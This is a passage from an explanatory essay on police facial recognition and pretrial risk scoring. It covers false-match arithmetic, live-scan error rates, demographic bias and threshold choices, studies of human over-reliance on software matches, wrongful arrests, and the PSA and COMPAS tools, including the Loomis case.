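Suppose a database holds one million faces and the system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. Each search will then return one false candidate on average. If the culprit is in the database half the time, and the search finds him 95% of the time when he is there, it will return 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 correct candidates on average. The share of returned candidates who are right is

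0.475 / (0.475 + 1) = 0.475 / 1.475,

or about 32%.

More generally, let N be the number of stored faces, f the false match rate for each comparison, p the chance that the culprit is in the database and t the chance that the search finds him if he is. The share of candidates who are right is then

pt / (pt + Nf).

Some searches will return nobody, and others will return several people. If false matches occur independently, about 41% of the searches that return anyone will return only innocent people.

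The share of candidates who are the culprit depends heavily on the match threshold and the size of the database. If a stricter threshold cuts the false match rate to one in ten million and finds the culprit 90% of the time instead of 95%, about 82% of candidates will be the culprit. With the original threshold and a database of ten million faces, the share falls to about 5%. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but even if that chance rises from 50% to 80%, the share is only about 7%.

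A strong algorithm can do far better than the 32% in the example. If it found 99% of culprits and returned about 0.003 false candidates per search, as in the NIST figures, more than 99% of its candidates would be right. Matching those figures would require photographs as good as the test images and an equally strict threshold.

A list of fixed length with no threshold does much worse. If it always contains 20 different people, at most one of them can be the culprit. With the same 50% chance that he is in the database and, if he is, the same 95% chance that the list includes him, only about 2.4% of the faces shown to detectives will be his. The list can still be useful if detectives treat it as 20 people to investigate and remember that all 20 may be innocent.

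### Errors per scan and errors per alert

Western Australia's police trialled live face recognition from June to October 2026. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports that after three months they had scanned 905,117 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of which were wrong. The police gave the error rate as 0.0009% of faces scanned, but the wrong alerts made up 3.8% of all alerts.

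The Western Australia Police Force's final figures, in its *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, were slightly better. The table compares them with results from two British forces. The figures for London's Metropolitan Police come from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, and the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The British Transport Police figures come from *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

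| Police force | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, as a share of scans | Wrong, as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, full trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | More than 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| British Transport Police, 2026 pilot | More than 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The two British forces had the same error rate per scan, yet almost all of the Met's alerts were right and the only alert from the station cameras was wrong. This is because the Met's cameras recognised about 2,000 people on the watchlist, while the station cameras recognised none.

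Someone deciding whether to walk past a camera needs to know the error rate per scan, which is the chance that the system will wrongly flag her. An officer who has just received an alert needs the error rate per alert, which varies from place to place because it depends on the base rate, the share of people scanned who are on the watchlist. At the Perth Royal Show, Western Australia's police scanned 223,749 faces and received 15 alerts. At the trial's average error rate per scan, one or two of those alerts, or about 10%, would have been wrong.

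Live systems used to do much worse. Big Brother Watch cites earlier South Wales Police figures in which 2,825 of 3,140 alerts (90%) were false.

None of these figures shows how many people on a watchlist walked past without an alert. To measure that, researchers have to send known people through the crowd. The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software on video of volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, and it recognised them 89% of the time at a threshold of 55. The rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, although different volunteers took part on different days.

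### Who receives the false matches

In the laboratory's Cognitec test, at a threshold of 0.80, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match 0.04% of the time for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women.

At 0.90 the program made no false matches, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the White volunteers and only 87% of the Black volunteers. The stricter setting protected innocent people in every group. It also made the program less likely to find a Black suspect than a White one, which could matter to crime victims.

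The laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if police searches followed the ethnic and gender mix of arrests in England and Wales. By its figures, Black women accounted for about 1% of arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would make up 9% of the false candidates. White men accounted for 69% of arrests and would make up 29% of the false candidates. These estimates assume a database with equal numbers of each group, which the real one is unlikely to have. A database with more White men would produce more false matches to White men.

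The Conversation suggests that lower accuracy on non-white faces is no longer a problem with the systems now used in the UK. The Cognitec results contradict this for the national database, though newer programs may do better.

Live results can be harder to interpret because they include few errors. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds, and the force said that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. Assuming the errors were independent, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 5% of the time if half of the people scanned were Black, and about 0.3% of the time if a third were.

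### Who chooses the settings

In Western Australia, the police set the threshold themselves. An officer of at least superintendent rank approves each deployment and considers which categories of people to put on the list. The state's information commissioner did not help design the trial, according to OIC WA (2026).

British forces also make many of these choices themselves. The Met and South Wales Police use a threshold of 0.64 on software from the Japanese company NEC, and South Wales requires a full written rationale for lowering it. Essex Police has used a threshold of 55 on Corsight's software. The two programs use different scales, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone which force is stricter.

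Essex Police seems to have confused the two scales. In its impact assessment, the force promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false positives even across demographic groups. But as Big Brother Watch pointed out, that figure came from a test of NEC's software, which Essex did not use (Biometric Update, *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*). The force commissioned two studies, which differed on the risk of bias, and in 2026 it paused its deployments to work with Corsight on the software and revise its own procedures.

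The National Physical Laboratory's Corsight test found no statistically significant demographic differences at a setting of 55. But it recorded only seven false alerts at that setting, involving three people, so it could easily have missed a real difference. At 50, Black women had significantly more false alerts than other groups. The laboratory judged that setting unfair with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, because it would wrongly flag Black women at a rate above 1 in 1,000, the limit police guidance suggests for most operations. It judged the same setting fair with a watchlist of 1,800. Whether the program passes can therefore depend on the setting and the watchlist size, both of which police choose.

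The biggest dispute was over the match threshold for the national database. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. After forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, the council reversed the change. Wilding and Boffey say this happened a month after the increase, but Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that an official inspection found the council announced the increase in November 2024 and reversed it later that month.

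At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. Some of the lost matches must have been useful, because a blurred picture of the right person can score below a strict threshold. But the count of possible matches includes wrong ones, so it cannot show whether the stricter setting was worse overall. The inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they were using the technology, and could not clearly show that it had improved their performance.

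The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. The Home Office says that, at this threshold, the program finds more than 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's test, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the demographic differences were large. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. It called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The government plans to give police a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, in 2027.

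Police also decide whose faces the software can return. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, by the inspectorate HMICFRS, reports that forces had kept some custody images they should have deleted. Those images remained searchable, so the people in them could appear as false matches in any of the more than 300,000 searches British police request each year.

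## What officers do with a face match

A common rule in policing is that a face match is only a lead. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, whose detective had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested, has a policy that a match offers guidance but cannot establish probable cause without further investigation, according to Diario Judicial. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) believes a match should never be the sole basis for an arrest, according to Davis Vanguard's *Federal Lawsuit Challenges Florida Police Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026). The ACLU is supporting a Florida man who says police arrested him because they took a mistaken match for a reliable identification.

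"Further investigation" can mean that an officer compares the two pictures herself and decides whether they show the same person. It can also mean that she looks for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's face, such as phone records or an employer who knows where the suspect was that day. Comparing pictures is much quicker and can feel like an independent check, but people do it poorly in psychologists' tests.

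### Picking a face from a list

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists like those detectives see. They used software from Cognitec, whose program searches the UK's national police database, to search more than a million Australian passport photographs. Participants saw a passport applicant's picture above eight similar faces from the search, and had to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant was not there. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant.

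Students were right 45% of the time when the applicant was a middle-aged adult, and less often with teenagers and children. White and colleagues then gave a similar test, with 18 seconds for each list, to 24 passport officers who checked such lists at work, 48 untrained people, and seven specialist examiners who compare faces in suspected fraud cases. The officers were right 48.1% of the time, the untrained people 47.6%, and the examiners 69.1%.

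Anybody who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers. They would have caught no fraud, but the comparison shows how little the officers' judgement added to overall accuracy.

The lists without the applicant matter most for an innocent person. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, note that the students correctly rejected only 45% of these lists and picked a stranger from the other 55%.

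The software makes the task hard because it searches a huge database for the faces most like the one in the picture. When the right person is missing, the list consists of the closest lookalikes. White and colleagues think this explains why their participants did worse than people in earlier studies, where researchers had chosen the wrong faces by hand from much smaller collections. A police force that enlarges its database may therefore make the job harder for its officers as well as for the software.

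Practice did not seem to help the passport officers, who had worked in the job for about eight years on average. Those with longer service were no more accurate, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces, though they missed the right face about as often as everyone else. Such caution would suit police work, where a wrong pick can put someone in jail. But there were only seven examiners, and White and colleagues could not tell whether training, feedback from coworkers or natural ability made them better.

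### When the software has already answered

At an electronic passport gate, software compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph, and a member of staff, who may be watching up to seven gates, is supposed to catch its mistakes. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) modelled this job in three experiments with 30 students each.

Each student judged 210 pairs of photographs, of which 195 showed the same person and 15 showed different people. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved.

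In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels, but students were still 8 or 9 percentage points less accurate when the label was wrong than when it was right. In the second, the researchers warned that some labels were wrong and asked students to check each pair carefully. Pairs showing two different people matter most for catching an impostor. On those pairs, students were right 69% of the time if the label read "unresolved", 70% if it correctly read "different" and only 48% if it wrongly read "same".

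The third experiment first built students' trust in the labels. Students saw no wrong labels in the first two-thirds of the task, and in the first third they learned after each answer whether they had been right. When wrong labels then appeared, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 percentage points lower than with right labels. The exact figure is uncertain because each student saw only one wrong "same" label at that stage. An officer whose system has been right for months is in much the same position as these students.

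In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) ran a larger test with 376 volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity faces. The rest rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw no earlier judgments, a second believed a computer had already judged each pair, and a third believed another person had.

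Volunteers shown pairs of faces without labels mistook two different people for the same person 19% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when the label read "same" and fell to 17% when it read "different". Labels had the same effect whether volunteers were told they came from a person or a computer, although 18% of volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces and only 8% distrusted a computer's. A colleague who says two faces match may therefore sway a detective as much as the software does.

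Howard and colleagues also found that the labels worked by changing how much similarity volunteers required before answering "same". Volunteers who saw the label "same" accepted a weaker resemblance, but the labels left people's ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones roughly unchanged. This counts against the explanation, suggested by Fysh and Bindemann's results, that labels draw attention away from the faces. It also suggests that telling officers to look harder may not do much good, because the volunteers apparently were looking.

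The effect was smaller than in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, perhaps because Howard's labels were right only half the time. People may rely more on labels that have usually been right, which fits Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment. However, the two studies differed in other ways.

### Better than people alone, worse than the software alone

In those two studies the labels were made up and often wrong. Carragher and Hancock based theirs on the output of a real face recognition program and made them far more accurate. Participants first judged 84 pairs alone. In a second set of 84, some of them also saw the system's answer, which was right for 82 pairs. The researchers had truthfully told them it was 97.6% accurate.

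Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 people with a similar system, showing them each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants first answered without the system, then saw its answer and could change their own.

| Experiment | People with the system | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system | System alone |
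|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, answer only | 53 | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, answer and similarity score | 48 | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

In every row, the system helped people, but they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. In the first experiment, participants with the system got about 70 of 84 pairs right. They must have rejected about 12 of its right answers if they corrected neither of its two mistakes, and about 14 if they corrected both. Under the earlier condition for useful overrides, they needed to be more than 41 times (82/2) as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, which is unrealistic for people who are wrong about a quarter of the time on their own.

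Participants were also less accurate on the pairs of faces that the system got wrong after they saw its answer. In a later experiment, Carragher and Hancock made the system err only on pairs that people usually judge correctly, and participants still often accepted its wrong answers.

People relied more on the system under time pressure, changing their answers on 17.7% of pairs when they had two seconds to look, compared with 14.8% when they had ten. The system was usually right, so it helped people most when they had the least time. Hua and colleagues also expected hurried people to accept more of the system's errors, but found no statistically significant increase. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase.

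Hua's participants gave their own answer before seeing the system's, which is a common remedy for over-reliance. Many still gave up correct answers. When the system was wrong, participants who had described their first answer as a guess switched to the system's answer 33% of the time, compared with about 7% for those who had been "definitely" sure. The photographs had disappeared by then, so participants, unlike detectives, could not look at them again.

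In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of presenting an AI system's answers, in experiments with 94, 78 and 75 people. In the first, they told participants that the system was 95% accurate or 70% accurate, or gave no figure. Its real accuracy was about 93% throughout. Performance with the system did not differ significantly between these conditions. In every condition, people shown a wrong answer did worse than people shown no answer.

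Adding a similarity rating made people more certain of their decisions and slightly more accurate overall, but no better at rejecting the system's errors. Figures like the 93% match in Robert Dillon's case therefore warrant caution, because they can make a detective more confident without helping her spot a false match.

People vary widely in how well they compare faces. Kokje's participants did not beat the AI as a group, but in the first experiment 40 of the 94 beat it when they saw its answers and were not told how accurate it was, and 30 beat it without help. The pictures were closely cropped, full-face photographs, which are much easier to compare than a still from a shop camera. Even so, these differences suggest that police could gain a good deal by testing officers and giving the comparisons to those who are good at them, as White and colleagues also recommended.

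### Scores and criminal records

Search results often include information beyond a candidate's face. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested two common additions, a similarity score and information about the candidate's past, in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They asked 149 American adults to act as facial examiners. In each of two tasks, participants compared a real surveillance image of a suspect with three candidates supposedly returned by a search. The researchers had found the candidates online and presumed them all innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

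In one task, the researchers randomly gave the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the candidate scored 98 as most like the suspect, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.58 for the one scored 90 and 3.20 for the one scored 84. But the scores did not affect whom they picked, as the choices of the 110 people who chose somebody were split about evenly among the three scores.

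In the other task, one candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes before, one had been in prison when this crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The researchers assigned these histories at random too. Of the 84 people who chose a candidate, 51.2% picked the man with the criminal record, 26.2% the man who had been in prison at the time, and 22.6% the Coast Guard veteran.

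The experiment can't show that a criminal record is more dangerous than a score, because all the faces in the score task were white and all those in the criminal record task were Black. Most participants were white, and people generally find faces of another race harder to compare. Many participants were also inattentive. Only 14% passed a simple check of what they had read, and about a quarter of those who chose somebody chose a man who could not have been there.

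Still, the result is a concern for any police force that searches custody photographs. Everyone in such a database has been in custody, so a detective who opens a candidate's file may find the kind of history that swayed these volunteers. A record can be a legitimate reason to investigate someone. But if it also makes the candidate's face look more like the one in the picture, the detective will count it twice, once as background and again as part of the resemblance.

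Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores and personal histories until the officer has recorded a decision, and shuffling the candidates so that their order doesn't reveal their ranking. A second officer, who doesn't know the first one's decision, should then repeat the comparison. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding faces of people who cannot be guilty, such as people who had died before the crime, because picking one of them would reveal a mistake. At present every face on a candidate list is a possible suspect, so a detective who picks the wrong one gets no sign of it.

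### What volunteers can show about police

Apart from White's passport staff, the people in these experiments were students or members of the public. They had no training and no responsibility for what happened to the person in the picture. A detective has more time than Hua's participants had and may take the comparison more seriously.

Police would probably not do much better at comparing faces. White's officers did this work every day and were no more accurate than untrained people. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it, and that untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. They point out that experience helps only if people find out when they were wrong, and detectives may never learn that they wrongly dismissed a candidate. Professionals may also be no better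 at resisting suggestion. In a mock crime scene, misleading information swayed experienced investigators as much as it swayed undergraduates.

Police images are often worse than laboratory images. Passport photographs have to meet quality rules, while a security camera may capture only half a face in bad light.

The experiments cannot show how often police arrest the wrong person. White put the right face in half of the lists, and nobody knows how often police searches return it. The experiments also end when a participant picks a face, but a detective can then check an alibi or ask the candidate's bank where he used his card. The experiments provide strong evidence that comparing unfamiliar faces is unreliable, but almost none about these further checks. Whether a false match leads to an arrest depends largely on whether anyone makes the checks.

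### How a lookalike gets into the line-up

Officers sometimes check a face match by showing the candidate's photograph to a witness, but the witness can also pick the wrong person. In early 2023, Detroit police investigating a carjacking ran video from a petrol station through face recognition, which matched Porcha Woodruff. They put an old photograph of her in a photo line-up, and the victim picked her. Officers arrested Woodruff that February at her home while she was getting children ready for school. She was eight months pregnant and spent ten hours in jail. Police later admitted that she was the wrong suspect, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

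Police normally put a suspect in a line-up because of evidence other than his looks, such as a tip or a fingerprint. If he is innocent, he has no special resemblance to the culprit, so the witness has no more reason to pick him than anyone else in the line-up. A face search selects a suspect because he looks like the culprit, so even a witness with an excellent memory may pick an innocent man.

Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a line-up has six photographs. If the culprit is among them, the witness picks him 60% of the time. If he is not, the witness picks somebody 30% of the time. An innocent suspect who looks no more like the culprit than the other five do gets a sixth of those mistaken picks, so the witness picks him 5% of the time. The witness is therefore 12 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one (60/5).

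Suppose the innocent suspect came from a face search and looks much more like the culprit than the others do. If he attracts all the mistaken picks, the witness is only twice as likely to pick a guilty suspect (60%) as an innocent one (30%).

In the earlier example of a search through a million faces, about 32% of candidates were the culprit. If the witness picks such a candidate, a detective who treats the line-up as ordinary will put the chance of guilt at about 85%. Using the lookalike's figures, the chance is only about 49%. It could be lower still, because a close lookalike may also tempt witnesses who would otherwise have picked nobody.

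A witness who picks the face that the software matched may become surer of it afterwards, and a judge who reads that a victim identified the suspect may not realise that the software chose him first. According to Davis Vanguard, the ACLU warns that once the technology has produced a name, investigators may focus on evidence that supports the match and overlook evidence against it.

A department can also decide not to act on a match. Angela Lipps alleges that West Fargo police did this with the same match that led police in neighbouring Fargo to seek her arrest. If she is right, West Fargo police brought no charges because they wanted corroboration, and she spent more than five months in jail because Fargo police did not require it.

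The ACLU notes that people across the United States have reported other wrongful arrests after face matches. These cases show that the error happens repeatedly, but calculating its rate would also require knowing how many arrests followed a match and how many of those were right. The reports are also bound to be incomplete, because defendants who never hear about a face recognition search have no reason to report it. In Maryland, Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after police left face recognition out of their application for charges.

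### Live alerts

An officer who receives a live alert compares a watchlist photograph with the face of a person walking towards her, as staff do at a passport gate. She does so knowing that the system has already matched the two faces.

An officer who goes by looks alone will rarely improve on the system's answer. In the Metropolitan Police figures given earlier, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were right and 10 were wrong. To improve overall accuracy, an officer would have to be more than about 207 times as likely to reject a wrong alert as a right one. In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, students rejected 48% of wrong "same" labels and 15% of right ones, so they were only about three times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one.

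An officer responding to a live alert can also ask the person's name and look at a bank card or driving licence, which gives her evidence that a detective with a still photograph doesn't have. This probably explains much of the difference in outcome between a false live alert and a false match in a database search. The BBC has reported that the Met's false alerts led to no arrests. A mistaken stop still harms someone who was merely walking past, and how serious the harm is depends on whether officers treat the alert as a reason to ask a question or to detain.

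Police tend to judge live facial recognition by the arrests it leads to. Western Australia's police credited their trial with 79 arrests in its first three months. Those arrests may well include people officers would not otherwise have found, but the total doesn't show how many. It also leaves out what happened to the people the system wrongly flagged.

### Requiring other evidence

In 2024, Detroit paid $300,000 to a man whom police had wrongly accused of shoplifting after a face match. Ed White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the city's police no longer arrest people solely on face recognition results, or on photo line-ups that come from a face search. Without the restriction on line-ups, a detective could satisfy the rule by showing the software's candidate to a witness.

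That is roughly what happened to Woodruff, and she lost her lawsuit. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but held that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The officer had not immediately known of any evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Her lawyer argued that police should have kept investigating, and said he would appeal.

Osorio's case in Kentucky had no such line-up. A man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez had shown the bank a Texas driving licence, which the detective, Ryan Kilmer, found was fake. According to Diario Judicial, the software linked the man's face to a police photograph of Osorio and to a Facebook profile under a third name. Kilmer concluded that the profile belonged to Osorio, but the court record does not explain why. In the court's images, Osorio and the man at the bank are both Black men with facial hair, but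 their heads, features, haircuts and complexions differ.

Kilmer swore in his complaint that the police photograph came from investigative tools, and that he had compared it with the video and the two men matched. The complaint therefore recorded a human review, but of the kind that had proved unreliable in the experiments. A grand jury then indicted Osorio, and prosecutors did not drop the case until May 2025. A call to his employer in Nebraska might have established his alibi before his arrest.

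Osorio sued Kilmer for unlawful arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer asked the court to decide the case without hearing evidence. He argued that Osorio had no valid claim and that he himself had qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Osorio responded by amending his complaint to allege that Kilmer's sworn statements were deliberately or recklessly false or misleading.

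In 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith accepted the amended complaint and held that a detective may not leave the assessment of probable cause to AI. HeadTopics' *ケンタッキー州のAI顔認識逮捕が憲法違反と判定 連邦裁判官の歴史的判決*, a Japanese news summary, reports that he also rejected the immunity defence. If so, individual officers could be held personally liable for an arrest based on a match alone. The judge was assuming that Osorio's allegations were true, and Osorio still has to prove them, so HeadTopics is wrong to present the ruling as a final finding that Kilmer broke the law.

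The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. If Kilmer had shown Osorio's photograph to the bank teller and she had picked it, he would formally have had more evidence than the software's match. Levy's decision suggests that some courts would accept her identification, but under Detroit's rule it would not be enough for an arrest.

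## How a defendant's risk score is built and turned into a recommendation

After an arrest, a court has to decide whether the defendant can go home before trial, and on what conditions. Many American courts consult a risk tool first. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates how a defendant will behave from how people with similar records behaved. It needs no interview, and because the point values are public, anyone with the defendant's record can work out his score by hand.

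### What the tool predicts and what the court decides

The PSA estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, to be arrested again before trial, and to be arrested for a violent offence. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, a missed hearing counts only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, and a new arrest counts even if police just issue a summons.

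Both outcomes therefore depend partly on officials' decisions. If two defendants oversleep and miss court but only one judge issues a warrant, only one defendant is counted as having "failed to appear". If people in two neighbourhoods carry drugs equally often but police search twice as many people in one of them, its residents will be arrested for drugs about twice as often, and any convictions that follow will raise their scores next time. Wrongful arrests count too. If Alain Osorio had been awaiting trial when police arrested him on a mistaken face match, that arrest would have met the PSA's definition of a new criminal arrest.

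Under the legal principles in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a judge should choose the least restrictive conditions that give reasonable assurance that the defendant will return to court and, where state law makes it relevant, won't endanger anyone. A high score means that a defendant may miss court, but the judge still has to decide which conditions would bring him back. The guide cites research in which reminders improved appearance rates by about 30% to 50%, whereas studies of pretrial monitoring have mostly not found that it reduces arrests.

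### One defendant's points

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old named Daniel for theft. He already has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, for which he did not go to jail. He missed one hearing last year and one three years ago. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the factor is not used in that prediction.

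| Factor | Daniel | Missed hearing | New arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
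| Missed hearings in past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing before that | Yes | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **5** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **5 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The PSA converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6. For violence, it produces only a flag, which requires at least four points.

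Small facts can change a score. If police had arrested Daniel after his 23rd birthday, he would have had five points for a new arrest instead of seven, and a score of 4. His pending charge adds three points to that total, while a felony conviction would add only one. The charge is unproven, but it counts against him at this hearing even if prosecutors drop it next month.

In *Evidence to Move Forward*, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) tested the PSA on 7,077 people in Multnomah County, Oregon. Of those with Daniel's score for missing court, 5 out of 6, 43.6% missed at least one hearing, compared with 14.5% of those who scored 1. A score of 5 therefore does not mean a five-in-six chance of missing court. A randomly chosen person who missed court would have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 63% of the time, while guessing at random would give 50%. The figure was about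 66% for new arrests and 52% for the violence flag.

### Changing a cut-off

Local officials decide how the PSA's scores become a recommendation. They write a table, which the developer calls a Release Conditions Matrix, that assigns conditions to each combination of scores. Suppose Daniel's county uses a simple table based on the higher of his two scores, then moves one cut-off.

| Higher score | Original recommendation | After the change |
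|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Release without conditions | Release without conditions |
| 3 or 4 | Monthly phone call | Monthly phone call |
| 5 | Weekly phone call | Detention |
| 6 | Detention | Detention |

Under the original table, the recommendation is to let Daniel go home and have him phone in every week. After the change, the recommendation is to keep him in jail, even though his record and the prediction are the same.

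This county ignores the developer's guidance, which is to keep detention out of the table because a judge should decide on it under state law, after a hearing. Multnomah follows the guidance and uses the scores only to decide how closely to monitor defendants. However, a sample table from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, includes a presumption of detention for violent felony charges.

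Different people made each of the choices behind Daniel's result. The developer picked the factors and weights using about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. Local officials write the table. Skog and Lacoe's *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* says that in that city they included the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney. Legislatures decide whether judges must consider the result. In 2016, Kentucky's statutes required judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing, while Idaho's required only that certain reports include reoffending rates for each risk level.

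Local officials can also decide whether judges see a prediction. In a table published by the City of New Orleans, a violence flag raises the defendant's risk by one level. Multnomah officials left the flag out of the report judges receive, and Lovins and Magnuson's results support that decision.

### What a cut-off costs

If the county detains 100 people with Daniel's score, and they resemble the people in Multnomah, about 44 of them would otherwise have missed court and the other 56 would have attended every hearing. The county therefore detains about 2.3 people for each person it prevents from missing court.

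More generally, let p be the share of a group who would miss court, H the harm when one person misses court, and D the harm of detaining one person. Detaining the whole group does less harm than releasing it only if pH is greater than D, which means

H/D > 1/p.

A county that detains people at Daniel's level therefore treats a missed court date as more than 2.3 times as bad as jailing someone before trial. Few people would say so openly, but the cut-off implies it even if the officials who set it never discussed the ratio.

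Violence may justify a lower cut-off because H is much larger. In Multnomah, 10.1% of people with a violence flag were arrested for a new violent offence, so detaining everyone with the flag would mean holding about ten people for each such arrest prevented. Among people without the flag, the rate was 5.8%, which would mean holding about 17 people for each arrest prevented. Communities could agree on these figures and still disagree about whether to detain either group.

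The ratios also assume that the county would do nothing more to get defendants to court if it released them. If reminders reduced the share of people like Daniel who miss court from 44% to 30%, detaining 100 of them would prevent only 30 from missing court, so the county would have to detain about 3.3 people for each person it kept from missing court.

Statistics can guide some of the grouping. The PSA's developers gave three and four points for missing court the same score because they found no clear difference in outcomes. But officials still have to decide how to treat each group, and a county adopting the PSA starts without knowing how often people with each score fail locally. In Multnomah, people who scored 6 for missing court missed it at almost the same rate (43.2%) as those who scored 5, yet Daniel's original county would have jailed people who scored 6 and phoned those who scored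 5.

### COMPAS and the Loomis case

Daniel's lawyer can check every point in his score, but a defendant assessed with COMPAS can't do the same. Northpointe, now equivant, developed COMPAS to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders. It uses criminal records and an interview to produce scores from 1 to 10. The R Street Institute (2023) lists the kinds of information it considers, including family, employment and living situation, but the company keeps the specifics secret.

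Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. His presentence report warned that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison, or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation and imposed six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

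Loomis argued that the use of his COMPAS score at sentencing violated his right to due process because he could not verify the accuracy of a secret calculation, the score described a group instead of him, and COMPAS took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers in it, one of which recorded 12 arrests. It also held that group data could help a judge who weighed other factors too. On gender, the court said that including it made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in choosing his sentence.

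The first answer is weak because Loomis could confirm the 12 arrests that went into his score without learning how much they had raised it. Secrecy also affected the argument about gender. Loomis believed COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court approved the use of gender without establishing who was right.

It also mattered that the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but he said so after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody could test his claim by sentencing Loomis again without the score.

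The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report that includes COMPAS must carry these limits and five warnings:

- The company has kept the weights and calculations secret.
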